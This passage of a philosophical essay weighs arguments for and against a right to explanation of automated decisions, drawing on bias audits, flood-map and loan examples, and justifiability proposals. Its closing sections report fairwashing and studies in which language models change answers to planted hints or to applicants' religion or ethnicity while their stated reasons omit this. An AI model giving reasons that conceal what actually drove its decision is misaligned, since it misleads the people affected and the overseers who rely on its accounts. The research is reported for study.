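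Openness without justification may not help either. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses its Family Screening Tool to score the risk that a child will be maltreated. The county published extensive information about the tool and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers disagree about whether the tool produces racial disparities. Pamuk complains that county officials never defended the trade-offs behind it in a public forum that the families most affected could use.

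Justifying a system as a whole does not give people what they need to contest an individual decision. If the State Department's software confused a student with someone else of the same name, a full public defence of the policy would not get her visa back, because she would need the evidence in her own case.

### Citizens, representatives and experts

Satisfying Lazar's reasonably competent citizens would demand a lot of a company, but this audience does not include everybody. Bentham had a similar view, dividing the public into the majority who pay little attention to politics, those who borrow their opinions from others, and those who judge for themselves. He thought publicity would directly improve only the last group's judgement, but he expected their better opinions to spread.

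Experts can stand in for citizens in checking what a system does, but not in deciding whether the result is acceptable. Checking that the platform removes nine lawful videos for every infringing one requires specialists with access to its records. Whether nine is too many is a political question that their training does not qualify them to settle. This suggests that the public should choose the auditors and see their results in plain language, which would also ease Pamuk's worry about specialists who work for the developers.

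*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that institutions do three things when they use systems whose individual decisions nobody can explain: publish stable principles stating what a system is for and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

Lazar allows institutions to explain some things to elected representatives instead of directly to the public. That is sensible, but it weakens the earlier argument about equality. If an agency explains itself only to a parliamentary committee, most citizens still cannot tell whether it treats people as equals. Lazar could say that citizens have good reason to rely on the committee because they can vote its members out. The value of publicity would then depend on the committee's willingness to ask awkward questions.

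### Banks and employers

Lazar's earlier draft distinguishes three ways the public can authorise an institution's power. A government department acts in the people's name. A platform that enforces copyright acts on their behalf, because it does a job they could have given to a public body. Most companies act only by the people's leave, which means the public permits them to do business but is not represented by them. Such a company must be able to show that it has permission, though it may not have to meet the standards of procedural legitimacy.

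A bank that lends its own money seems to act with the public's permission. If so, this argument would require it to show that it holds a banking licence, but not to explain why it refused the loan applicant. The later version of Lazar's paper drops the distinction and focuses on high-stakes governing power. That could cover a credit-scoring company whose scores nearly every lender uses, since it can shut people out of borrowing altogether. An employer clearly sets and enforces rules for its staff, so under this argument staff have a better claim than the job applicants it turns away.

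*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) goes further and treats private firms as agents of the public, for certain purposes, whenever their algorithms affect people's rights. On this view, discrimination and consumer protection laws make firms responsible for carrying out the public's will that decisions not be arbitrary or biased. But a legal duty does not normally make someone an agent of the public, just as drivers who obey the speed limit are not driving on the public's behalf.

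The argument from public authority still gives good grounds for a narrower duty. A public that forbids lenders to discriminate has an interest in knowing whether they do, and outsiders can rarely find out without the lenders' own figures. A bank may therefore have to show that its model treats women lawfully. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her would still need Vredenburgh's argument.

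### When secrecy is justified

Some systems stop working if everyone knows the rules. If a benefits agency announced that it checks every claim above £900 a month, dishonest claimants would ask for £899. Lazar accepts that this kind of risk sometimes overrides the demand for an explanation, but points out that it is mainly a reason not to explain the rules to the people the agency is checking. The agency can still explain them in private to elected representatives, just as an army can explain its use of AI to representatives of the people it protects without telling the enemy.

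Taken literally, Kant's test would condemn the £900 rule, because cheats would evade the rule if the agency announced it. But the agency needs secrecy to stop those cheats, not to prevent everyone from resisting an injustice. It can openly say that it keeps its selection rules secret, and honest claimants have reason to accept this if fraud leaves less money for them. An agency would not have this justification for hiding a rule that checked people from one district more often because they seldom appeal. Publishing that rule would not help anyone cheat, so the agency's only reason to hide it would be to avoid outrage.

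Making the policy of secrecy public, then, is not enough. The second agency could also say that it keeps its selection rules secret to prevent fraud, and most people would find that reasonable. For such a policy to deserve acceptance, an agency must also disclose facts such as what kinds of data it never uses, how often its checks find nothing wrong, and who outside the agency reads the actual rules. An independent inspector who read the second agency's rules would discover how it treated the district.

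Secrecy about why the agency checked a claim also does not justify secrecy about what it found. If it stops a woman's benefits because her bank statements show wages she did not declare, it can show her the statements without telling her why it checked her claim. She can then point out that the wages belong to her sister, who shares the account.

Platforms have a better case for secrecy about their spam rules than about their copyright rules. A spammer who learns which words the filter catches will choose different words and send the same advertisement. If the music teacher learns that the platform allows clips of up to five seconds, she will probably shorten hers.

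## Arguments that there is no such right

Cordasco and Véliz deny only that an interest in self-advocacy can by itself support a general right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue more broadly that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They examine the versions they consider most plausible and popular: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. Maclure, for example, bases a duty to justify decisions on public reason, while Pamuk wants officials to justify whole systems. Karlan and Kugelberg conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

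### Superfluous, impossible or second best

A right to an explanation looks superfluous if people can have an official decide their case again. Suppose a council's software rejects a man's claim for help with his rent because it misread £750 on his tenancy agreement as £75. He mainly wants the money, and he will get it if an official who hasn't seen the software's result decides the claim again from the original documents. He doesn't need to learn what went wrong.

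But he has to ask for the new decision. If the council tells him only that he does not qualify, he may believe it and not ask. Officials could decide every refused case again without being asked, but the council would then lose much of what it saved by automating. Critics also cannot argue that the right is unnecessary when a law already makes the council give reasons, because such a law would itself create a right to an explanation.

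The impossibility objection applies to some demands for public reason. A fire service might use a model to choose which buildings to inspect, and a restaurant owner might ask why inspectors came to her restaurant and not the one next door. The fire service can publicly defend the model if inspectors now find twice as many hazards. But if the ranking depends on how hundreds of values interact, perhaps nobody can give citizens a reason they could accept or reject for ranking her restaurant above the other.

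Rawls, however, meant public reason for basic political questions. A defender can apply it to the choice to adopt the model, which the fire service can explain at length. The service could then meet the demand, though the restaurant owner would learn little about her own case.

Explaining a whole system can also be a poor way to find out whether people are treated fairly. Suppose a hospital uses software to order its waiting list for hip operations, and patients want to know whether people in equal pain wait about equally long. Even if the software ranks patients perfectly, staff might move their friends up the list. A comparison of actual waiting times would reveal this, but a description of the software would not. Someone at the hospital would still have to defend how much pain should count compared with being unable to work, because waiting times cannot settle that. The objection therefore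 works against technical descriptions of a system but is weaker against the justification Pamuk has in mind.

### When only an explanation will help

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation can secure an important good, such as catching an unjustified decision about an individual. They think these cases are too rare and scattered to ground something as weighty as a right.

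Defenders can answer that people have rights to many things they seldom need. Most people never stand trial, and many of those who do are guilty. Everyone still has a right to a fair trial, because a wrongful conviction is serious and nobody can tell beforehand who will face one. On Vredenburgh's account, a right has to protect a weighty and widespread interest. The interest in not losing one's income by mistake is widespread even if few people lose theirs that way.

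The rarity of errors that only an explanation would reveal still matters, because it raises the cost of correcting each one. Suppose an agency rejects 10,000 claims a year, 500 of them wrongly. Fresh decisions on request correct 480 of these, but the other 20 would be found only if the claimants saw an explanation. The agency cannot identify those 20 people in advance, so it has to offer explanations to all 10,000. At £2 per explanation, this costs £20,000, or £1,000 for each error it corrects. At £300 per explanation, it costs £3 million, or £150,000 for each error.

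Even £3 million may be tolerable by Vredenburgh's test if millions of taxpayers share it, because each would lose little. It is harder to defend if the agency finds the money by dismissing caseworkers and, as a result, people with valid claims wait months longer for their rent. The agency could spend less by explaining decisions only when somebody asks, but some of the 20 would never ask.

The distribution of the cases also matters. If they occur unpredictably among music recommendations, parking fines and loan refusals, a right broad enough to include them all would cover an enormous number of decisions. If most of them involve benefits and credit, lawmakers can limit the right to those areas. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is therefore a strong reason not to require explanations everywhere, but it does not rule out a right in areas where errors are serious and explanations are easy to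 provide.

### Whether the wanted explanations exist

Taylor starts with why people want explanations. They may want to know how an institution uses its power, whether it treats people fairly, how to pursue their own goals, or whether a system causes wider social harm. Simply naming the factor that made the difference to a decision often does not help with these questions. A lender might truthfully tell an applicant that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. She can start building one, but she cannot judge whether the refusal was fair without knowing why loan history counts. It might indicate responsible use of credit, or merely correlate with affluence, in which case the rule favours people who already have money.

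Taylor's other example is a YouTube recommendation. A simple explanation might be that the video resembles what the viewer has watched before. A more detailed one might add that the earlier videos promoted conspiracy theories, and that people who watch such videos are especially likely to keep watching. Similarity is the difference maker in both explanations, but only the more detailed one reveals anything exploitative.

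Such detail may be unavailable. Taylor treats this as an open empirical question, and later work gives some support to both sides. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) observes that researchers have struggled to apply methods for explaining individual outputs to complex systems. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, also describe a persistent gap between what a meaningful right to explanation needs and what machine learning can deliver. On the other hand, Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that counterfactual explanations take little computation and do not require anyone to examine the model's internal workings. A lender, for example, can rerun an application with a longer loan history and see whether the result changes. Rough difference makers can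 therefore often be found, but the finer ones that Taylor thinks people need may not be available.

An institution that cannot explain its system may also be at fault for choosing it. A driver whose car has no brakes is still at fault for failing to stop, and a welfare agency that cannot explain its decisions might similarly have a duty to use a simpler system. This reply fails if the simpler system would be much worse at getting people what they are entitled to. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) notes that several studies looked for a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability and did not find one, so the agency should have to show that it faces such a trade-off.

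Taylor's deeper objection is that software has no reasons of its own to give someone who asks why loan history should count. Taylor compares asking an automated system for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the software may have reasons, but Taylor thinks this rarely helps, because companies often keep them secret.

That is an odd basis for denying a right to disclosure, because a lender can owe an explanation even if it refuses to give one, just as a debtor still owes a debt after refusing to pay it. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) similarly argues that an algorithm's complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation of a life-changing decision.

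The objection is stronger if the lender does not know why loan history predicts repayment. The lender can then defend the model by saying that it predicts well, but cannot say why loan history deserves any weight. It could at least admit this, and an applicant or a regulator could argue that a lender should not rely on a factor it does not understand.

Such a lender may be doing something wrong even if nobody asks it to explain itself. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration. These duties concern both what decision-makers know and how they act, and opaque systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate them, the paper argues. The lender might wrong an applicant by never finding out whether her loan history was a good reason to refuse her. Giving customers better explanations would not correct that,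 because the lender would first have to understand its own decisions.

Robbins argued in 2019 that a requirement for explicable AI defeats its own purpose, because an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and those people could have programmed the decision without machine learning. But knowing which considerations are acceptable doesn't seem to be enough to program a decision. A bank may know that it can consider missed payments but not religion, without knowing how much weight to give a missed payment from three years ago. Machine learning can help set the weight, and an explanation can reveal whether the model has started to rely on something like religion.

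Finally, Taylor argues that the right would be radical, since it would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Banking, education, medicine, policing and social media would all need an overhaul. Taylor accepts that this may be worth doing but says the case for it must be very strong. Taylor's estimate of the changes needed assumes that explanations in general must be detailed enough to serve all the purposes on Taylor's list. A right to see the data and the main factors behind a refusal would require much less change, though it would not reveal whether a platform spreads conspiracy theories.

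### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor proposes asking what automated decisions do to people instead of why systems make them. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without finding out how it does so. Taylor compares this with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which shifts attention from whether particular men hate women to what women face, so that people can object to what a man does without first establishing what he thinks.

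Writers on medicine have made similar arguments. According to Buijsman, Alex London argues that preferring explainable diagnostic programs to more accurate ones would leave some patients undiagnosed. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors may trust a system that reliably gives good results. They require expert knowledge to support the system's use, in addition to a high test score. A program that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail this requirement even if it scored well, since experts have no reason to think that faces reveal criminality.

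Buijsman relates these views to what Rawls called imperfect procedural justice, where a procedure is just if it produces the right result often enough. A criminal trial is the usual example, because even a fair one sometimes convicts an innocent person.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, also want less reliance on individual explanations, but for nearly the opposite reason to Taylor. They think meaningful information about algorithms is more technically feasible than people assume, but they worry that it gives people only the illusion of a remedy, since privacy law has often placed unreasonable burdens on individuals. They would keep individual rights but pay more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act for users.

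American lawmakers have tried both audits and explanations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that New York City requires bias audits and notice when employers use automated hiring tools, while a Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027 will require explanations of consequential decisions.

### What outcomes can do for one applicant

Good overall figures for lending and repayment would not reveal that the bank wrongly rejected the applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment. The bank never lent to her, so its records cannot show that she would have repaid. A regulator could make the bank lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects, which would show how many good applicants it turns away. But this would not show that she was one of them unless she was in the sample.

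A stricter standard of accuracy might not help either. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) ends by raising the possibility of a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the people it rates as 60 per cent likely to repay do repay. Suppose a bank tests its score by lending to 1,000 people rated at 60 per cent, ten of whom would have been rated at 90 per cent if their files did not contain other people's debts. If 60 per cent of the other 990 repay and 90 per cent of the ten do, 603 people repay (594 + 9), or 60.3 per cent. The score is almost perfectly calibrated even though ten people have the wrong rating.

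An audit of the files would do better. Suppose auditors check 200 of the bank's 10,000 refusals and find other people's debts in four of them. That suggests about 200 such errors in all. The regulator could order the credit agency to correct the way it matches records and the bank to decide the affected applications again. These orders would help the applicant if her error came from the same faulty method, even if she had never suspected anything. They would also help people who lack the time or confidence to complain, whom an explanation often would not help. But if a clerk had made a single typing error in her file, the audit would have only a 2 per cent chance of including it.

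Huang and Grote note that people who contest a decision have to find the error themselves. An outcome-based regime could remove that burden by making the bank prove that it decided correctly whenever an applicant objects. But to do so, the bank would have to tell her what was in her file and how much it counted, which is most of what she wanted explained.

Knowing outcomes can serve some of her other purposes. If the bank published that it lends to 30 per cent of applicants with less than two years in their jobs and to 80 per cent of those with more than six, she could plan around these figures without knowing anything about the model. The figures might mislead her, since people who stay in their jobs longer may also have missed fewer payments, and staying in her job would not erase the payments she has missed. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can protect fairness and autonomy,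 and leaves a more developed proposal to show how they would.

Accurate systems do not always lead to good outcomes, because people often make the final decision. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without help were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Another group could revise their answers after seeing the output of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They did no better, at 53.9 per cent, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, that people relied too much on the system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, and put less effort into checking the candidates.

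These results are a good reason to measure the final decisions as well as the model's accuracy, and a supporter of outcome-based evaluation can accept that. They do not show that explanations would have improved the decisions, and Buijsman acknowledges that the explanations now available typically fall short of what is needed. Buijsman recommends using opaque systems in roles where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, a recruiter might use one to find applications she had overlooked, then read and judge them herself.

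### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people demand more of software because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. They cite a researcher's remark that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. The credit checker is unlikely to mention the beard when explaining a refusal, and may not know that it influenced her. People usually explain a decision in a few sentences about the consideration they think was decisive.

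In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords recommended that regulators in some fields be able to require more transparent AI, even if it is less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep powerful systems out of the fields that could benefit most from them, although the people who now make decisions in those fields could not meet the same requirement.

However, they think there should be some right to explanation, and object only to the form of the right. Their objection applies to demanding a model's internal details, but not to asking a bank for the kind of practical reasons a good loan officer would give. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly distinguish how a system reached a decision from why the decision is correct.

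Karlan and Kugelberg similarly argue that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for others in similar areas of social and natural science policy, and that nothing justifies this difference. Flood maps may be an example. An environment agency's model may place a woman's house in a high-risk zone, which raises her insurance premium and lowers the house's value. She may understand the hydrology no better than a borrower understands a credit model. If she has no right to an explanation, it is not obvious why the borrower has one.

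But the comparison could equally suggest that both of them have such a right. The agency may have recorded the wrong height for her house, and she may be the only person who knows that the builders raised the ground before they laid the foundations. A central bank's decision to raise interest rates might cost her more than the flood map does, but that decision is not about her in particular, so the bank cannot have mistaken her house for another. Whether a decision is about a particular person is a better reason for treating it differently than whether it relies on software.

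There may still be reasons to ask more of automated systems in practice. Pamuk gives two. A person who wants to reverse a decision can discuss a caseworker's advice with the caseworker, and that advice is more likely to make sense to her than an algorithm's. And when people follow an algorithm's advice, they can make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. According to Taylor, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further and argue that automated systems should be more transparent than human beings. Pamuk's first reason, at least, is about how institutions use software, so it has little force against an agency that keeps its caseworkers and lets them overrule the program.

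### The same right whoever decides

The philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen defend a right to explanation but deny that it depends on whether a machine made the decision. They doubt that purely automated decisions exist, because even when software learns its own rules, people choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide to rely on the results. People also do not object to machines as such, since most happily let software choose their music or their route home.

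Jongepier and Keymolen imagine an overworked doctor who phones a patient to say that he has a heart problem and needs surgery, but explains nothing further. They argue that the patient has as much reason to complain as he would if a computer had made the diagnosis. He cannot decide sensibly about the operation without understanding why he needs it, so the lack of explanation affects his deliberative agency, which is roughly his ability to form his own reasons and act on them. A person therefore has a right to an explanation when a decision substantially affects this ability or undermines the means vital to it. The right applies whether a human or a machine made the decision, although automated systems may threaten the ability more often.

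Requiring human decision-makers to explain themselves too answers the charge of a double standard. If a bank must explain a refusal by its software, its loan officers must also explain theirs. This also makes the duty harder for institutions to avoid. If the rule covered only automated decisions, a bank might escape it by paying someone to glance at and approve each refusal. Jongepier and Keymolen also think the right lets people summon the human being behind the machine, which partly answers Taylor's worry that software has no reasons to give.

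The main difficulty is that the right may now be too broad. A woman whose husband leaves her without saying why may be unable to make sense of her life or plan the next part of it. Perhaps he ought to explain himself, but many people would hesitate to say that she has a right to an explanation, and more would object to enforcing it. Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, which would exclude the husband but still include the hospital and the bank. So the symmetry between human and automated decisions is easier to defend within institutions than in all areas of life.

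### Which decisions require an explanation

Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) examine in *Algorithmic decision-making* the common claim that people have a right to an explanation of high-stakes decisions but not of others. The claim is plausible for extreme cases, such as a prison sentence and a film recommendation, but the stakes can be hard to measure. Suppose a supermarket's software changes a cashier's shifts once a week, and each change costs her £15 in extra childcare. No single change seems important, but over 50 weeks she loses £750. She might reasonably ask how the software allocates shifts, even if she has no claim to an explanation of any one change.

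High stakes also do not guarantee that an explanation would be useful. If a city allocates 100 affordable flats by lottery among 3,000 families, the families who miss out lose something very important. Each can ask for evidence that the draw was random, but the city cannot tell them why it passed over their family in particular, because there was no reason.

A right to have every automated decision explained is therefore hard to defend. Automation alone does not create the right if Jongepier and Keymolen are correct, and many automated decisions matter too little to justify the effort of explaining them. Taylor's technical objection also defeats the right where nobody can produce a useful explanation and giving up the system would do more harm than keeping it, as may happen in medicine. The other objections mostly limit what institutions have to explain and how. For example, institutions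 need not describe a model's internal workings if they can give practical reasons, and they need not explain a decision where a fresh decision or an audit would do as much for the people affected.

These arguments are weak in the case of the man whose rent the council's software misread. The decision is about him, he may lose his home because of it, and the council already has the figure that caused the mistake. The council could easily tell him that it refused his claim based on a rent of £75, and he would see at once that the figure was wrong.

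## Whether people are owed the mechanism or the justification

The figure of £75 shows both how the council reached its decision and that the decision is wrong. In many other cases, knowing how a system reached a decision does not reveal whether the decision is correct. An account of the mechanism describes which data a system used and how it turned them into an output. A justification gives the considerations that make the decision correct, if it is correct. This is roughly the difference between causal and normative explanation, applied to a single case.

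### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used system, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward the top-scoring 3 per cent of patients and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

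Unlike most outside researchers, they knew what data the program used and what its developers had built it to predict. It used patients' insurance records, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

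The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients also cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because poverty and distrust of doctors kept some of them from getting treatment. A program that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

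The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu use this case to argue that judging whether an allocation is right requires knowing what it should depend on, as well as how the mechanism works. If the extra help should go to the patients with the greatest medical need, the program treated Black patients wrongly. If it should go to those who would benefit most, Muralidharan and Savulescu think spending might be a fair guide, because people who use less care may gain less from an offer of more. That seems doubtful here, since a dedicated nurse might help with the obstacles that keep someone from seeing a doctor. But their general point holds, because the hospital could not have learned which aim to choose from any description of the program.

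Knowing the mechanism was still essential for repairing the program. Because Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the program predicted costs, they could suggest that the manufacturer make it predict a combination of health and costs instead. In the manufacturer's national data, this change reduced excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent, compared with White patients who had the same scores. A justification for each selection would probably not have led anyone to this solution, because the hospital could truthfully have justified most of its selections by saying that the patients were seriously ill, and the people it wronged were the ones it left out.

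### A second model that supplies the reasons

Muralidharan and Savulescu want developers to aim for justifiability instead of transparency. A system is justifiable if it helps people understand why its decision is correct, whatever process produced the decision. They imagine an opaque model that makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject, including moral philosophy, that writes an argument for it. The argument need not match how the first model worked. A person reads the argument and decides whether to accept the recommendation.

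In one example, Dave has late-stage cancer, and his doctor, Susan, leans towards recommending chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years. The software recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group. Food is very important in Dave's culture, and he would see little point in living if side effects stopped him from enjoying it. Susan has overlooked this, and Dave does not see clearly how it bears on the choice. If they learned only that the software had used his ethnicity, they might reject good advice as prejudice, but they could see why the advice was good if a second model pointed out what chemotherapy would do to his appetite.

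Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifiability also does at least as well as transparency at securing fairness, helping people plan, letting them challenge decisions and supporting trust. An applicant who learns that a model penalises her race can do nothing about it. A banker who insists on good reasons would ignore the penalty, so the applicant would only have to meet reasonable standards, such as having an adequate income. A decision deserves a challenge only if it fails to meet the appropriate standards, regardless of how the software reached it. People mainly need to trust the doctor or banker, who can take responsibility for a recommendation only if she understands its merits.

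The example of Dave suits the argument unusually well, because Dave can check the reason against his own values. A man whose rent the council has misread is in a different position. He will notice the error if the second model's justification for the refusal is that a rent of £75 is easy to afford, but not if the justification mentions only his savings. In that case he will have lost the best clue to what went wrong. The mechanism is often good evidence of where to look for an error, even though it doesn't determine whether the refusal is correct.

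Much also depends on whether the human overrules bad recommendations. The doctors in the hospital Obermeyer studied received information from patients' records and could choose whom to enrol, and they enrolled a group that was 19.2 per cent Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have made the group 18.3 per cent Black, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 per cent. The doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the bias. Muralidharan and Savulescu could answer that nobody had given these doctors an argument about medical need, which their second model is supposed to provide.

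### Accuracy against reasons

One objection is that reasons add nothing to a good track record. Suppose one system is right 99 per cent of the time and gives no reasons, while another is right 80 per cent of the time and gives an argument for each answer. If they disagree, it seems that a doctor should follow the more accurate one.

Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that it depends on the argument. A good argument against the accurate system's answer may show that this case is among the 1 per cent it gets wrong. They compare this to a parole hearing, where showing that a psychiatrist usually predicts reoffending correctly is not enough. The prisoner wants to know how it could be true that she is still dangerous.

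Suppose the two systems, one 99 per cent accurate and the other 80 per cent, answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. The accurate system is right and the other wrong in 198 cases (1,000 × 0.99 × 0.20), and the reverse happens in 8 (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80). When they disagree, the accurate system is therefore right 96 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the doctor finds the other system's argument convincing in 7 of the 8 cases where it is right, but also in 20 of the 198 where it is wrong. Only 7 of the 27 arguments that convince her support the right answer, so she should still follow the accurate system. She would do better to follow the argument only if she were convinced in fewer than 7 of the 198 cases where it is wrong, or about 3.5 per cent.

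Some reasons meet that standard. If the argument is that the patient's notes record an allergy to the drug the accurate system recommends, the doctor can settle the matter by checking the notes. A general argument about the balance of risks is much less likely to meet the standard. The reply therefore works best for reasons people can easily check.

### Plausible but bad reasons

Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that a fluent argument may persuade people of something false, but they reply that an argument's soundness does not depend on whether people can recognise it. They add that developers can make a system reliable as well as justifiable, which leaves fewer wrong decisions to defend. They also think people are better at finding mistakes in others' arguments than at constructing sound ones, which is why scientists rely on peer review. On their view, any defence of a wrong decision must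 contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert might catch.

A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know how often the system's arguments will fool its doctors. These arguments can mislead by leaving things out, even if every statement in them is true.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, asked 83 people to judge which of eight candidates would pass the American bar exam. Participants first saw each candidate's profile and the output of a model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. One group saw little else. A second also saw figures on the model's accuracy, and a third saw those figures along with charts of the candidate's marks and profiles of similar candidates.

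All the added information was true, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair. The model's 93.7 per cent accuracy, for instance, was lower than the 94.8 per cent that would have come from passing every candidate. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

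The participants were not experts, and they saw charts and figures rather than a reasoned defence, so a trained loan officer reading an argument might do better. But the result counts against the hope that people will usually be able to recognise a bad decision by the errors in its defence.

### Reasons that hide the real ground

The most serious objection to justifiability, which Muralidharan and Savulescu raise themselves, is that a respectable reason written after the decision can conceal an improper one. A bank refuses a loan to Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680. The second model's explanation is that his score is below 720, but the first model rejects similar White applicants only if they score below 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who sees one case at a time notices nothing wrong.

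They reply that auditors should regularly compare the justifications for different decisions, and would need to do so even if the first model were opened up. Where past injustice has affected people's wealth, even an accurate and unbiased estimate of repayment is likely to use race or a proxy for it, such as an address. Finding race in the model therefore does not prove that the procedure was unfair, although they accept that the results may be. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they would hold software only to the standard for people, so they would judge the banker by whether her stated reasons are sensible and whether she applies them consistently.

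Muralidharan and Savulescu even allow for software that secretly holds Indian applicants to a cut-off of 710 while stating a cut-off of 700 for everyone. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, the banker makes the same decisions for the same reasons as she would without the software, and they consider her procedure fair. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applies, the stated rule will not support a refusal, so the banker can approve the loan.

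This is convincing when the justification is a single number, but credit files usually contain several strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the bank lends to 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, all of whom have recently changed jobs but never missed a payment, and whose rents and savings differ a little. The second model can justify each approval on the grounds that a clean record outweighs a short time in the job, and each rejection on the grounds that it doesn't, given the applicant's rent or savings. An auditor might be unable to show that any two of these justifications conflict. The totals would suggest that sex affected some decisions, but not which ones. To find out whether it affected a particular woman's, somebody would have to test the mechanism by running her application through the first model again, changing only her sex and whatever reveals it, though they wouldn't have to read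 the code.

Technical explanations can hide an improper ground too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews research on "fairwashing", which means making an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues studied how a company could build a substitute model that gives nearly the same outputs as an unfair one but has fair-looking explanations. Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to an output, can produce fair-looking explanations of a model that discriminates. So an auditor who suspects discrimination needs access to the model itself, not just to the company's explanations.

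### Whether language models state the reasons that drove their answers

The problem now arises in practice, because language models, the systems behind chatbots, readily write reasons for their own answers. Muralidharan and Savulescu suggest that models that write out their reasoning are arguably already justifiable in their sense. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system reached its output, and researchers have developed several ways to test this.

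Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

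Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models changed their answers to match the hint 10,276 times and acknowledged it in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent this time, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. Classifying the same responses differently raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent, so the exact rates mean little by themselves.

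Young also found a difference that matters more to a loan applicant, between the reasoning a model writes first and the answer it then gives the user. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Answers are usually shorter, which may explain some of the omissions. But a refusal letter is also short, and its reader would not see the longer reasoning either.

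Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions more like the bank's. They had seven language models decide on job interviews, loans and university places from pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, ethnicity or religion. They looked for characteristics that systematically shifted the decisions but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Gender or ethnicity met this test in most of the models, typically shifting approval rates by 2 to 6 percentage points.

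One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. This closely resembles Sam's case, except that the shift favoured the minority. All the shifts that Arcuschin and colleagues found for gender and ethnicity also favoured women and minorities. They caution that other differences between the paired applications may have affected the direction of the shifts, and they use "bias" to mean a systematic shift, not necessarily an unfair one.

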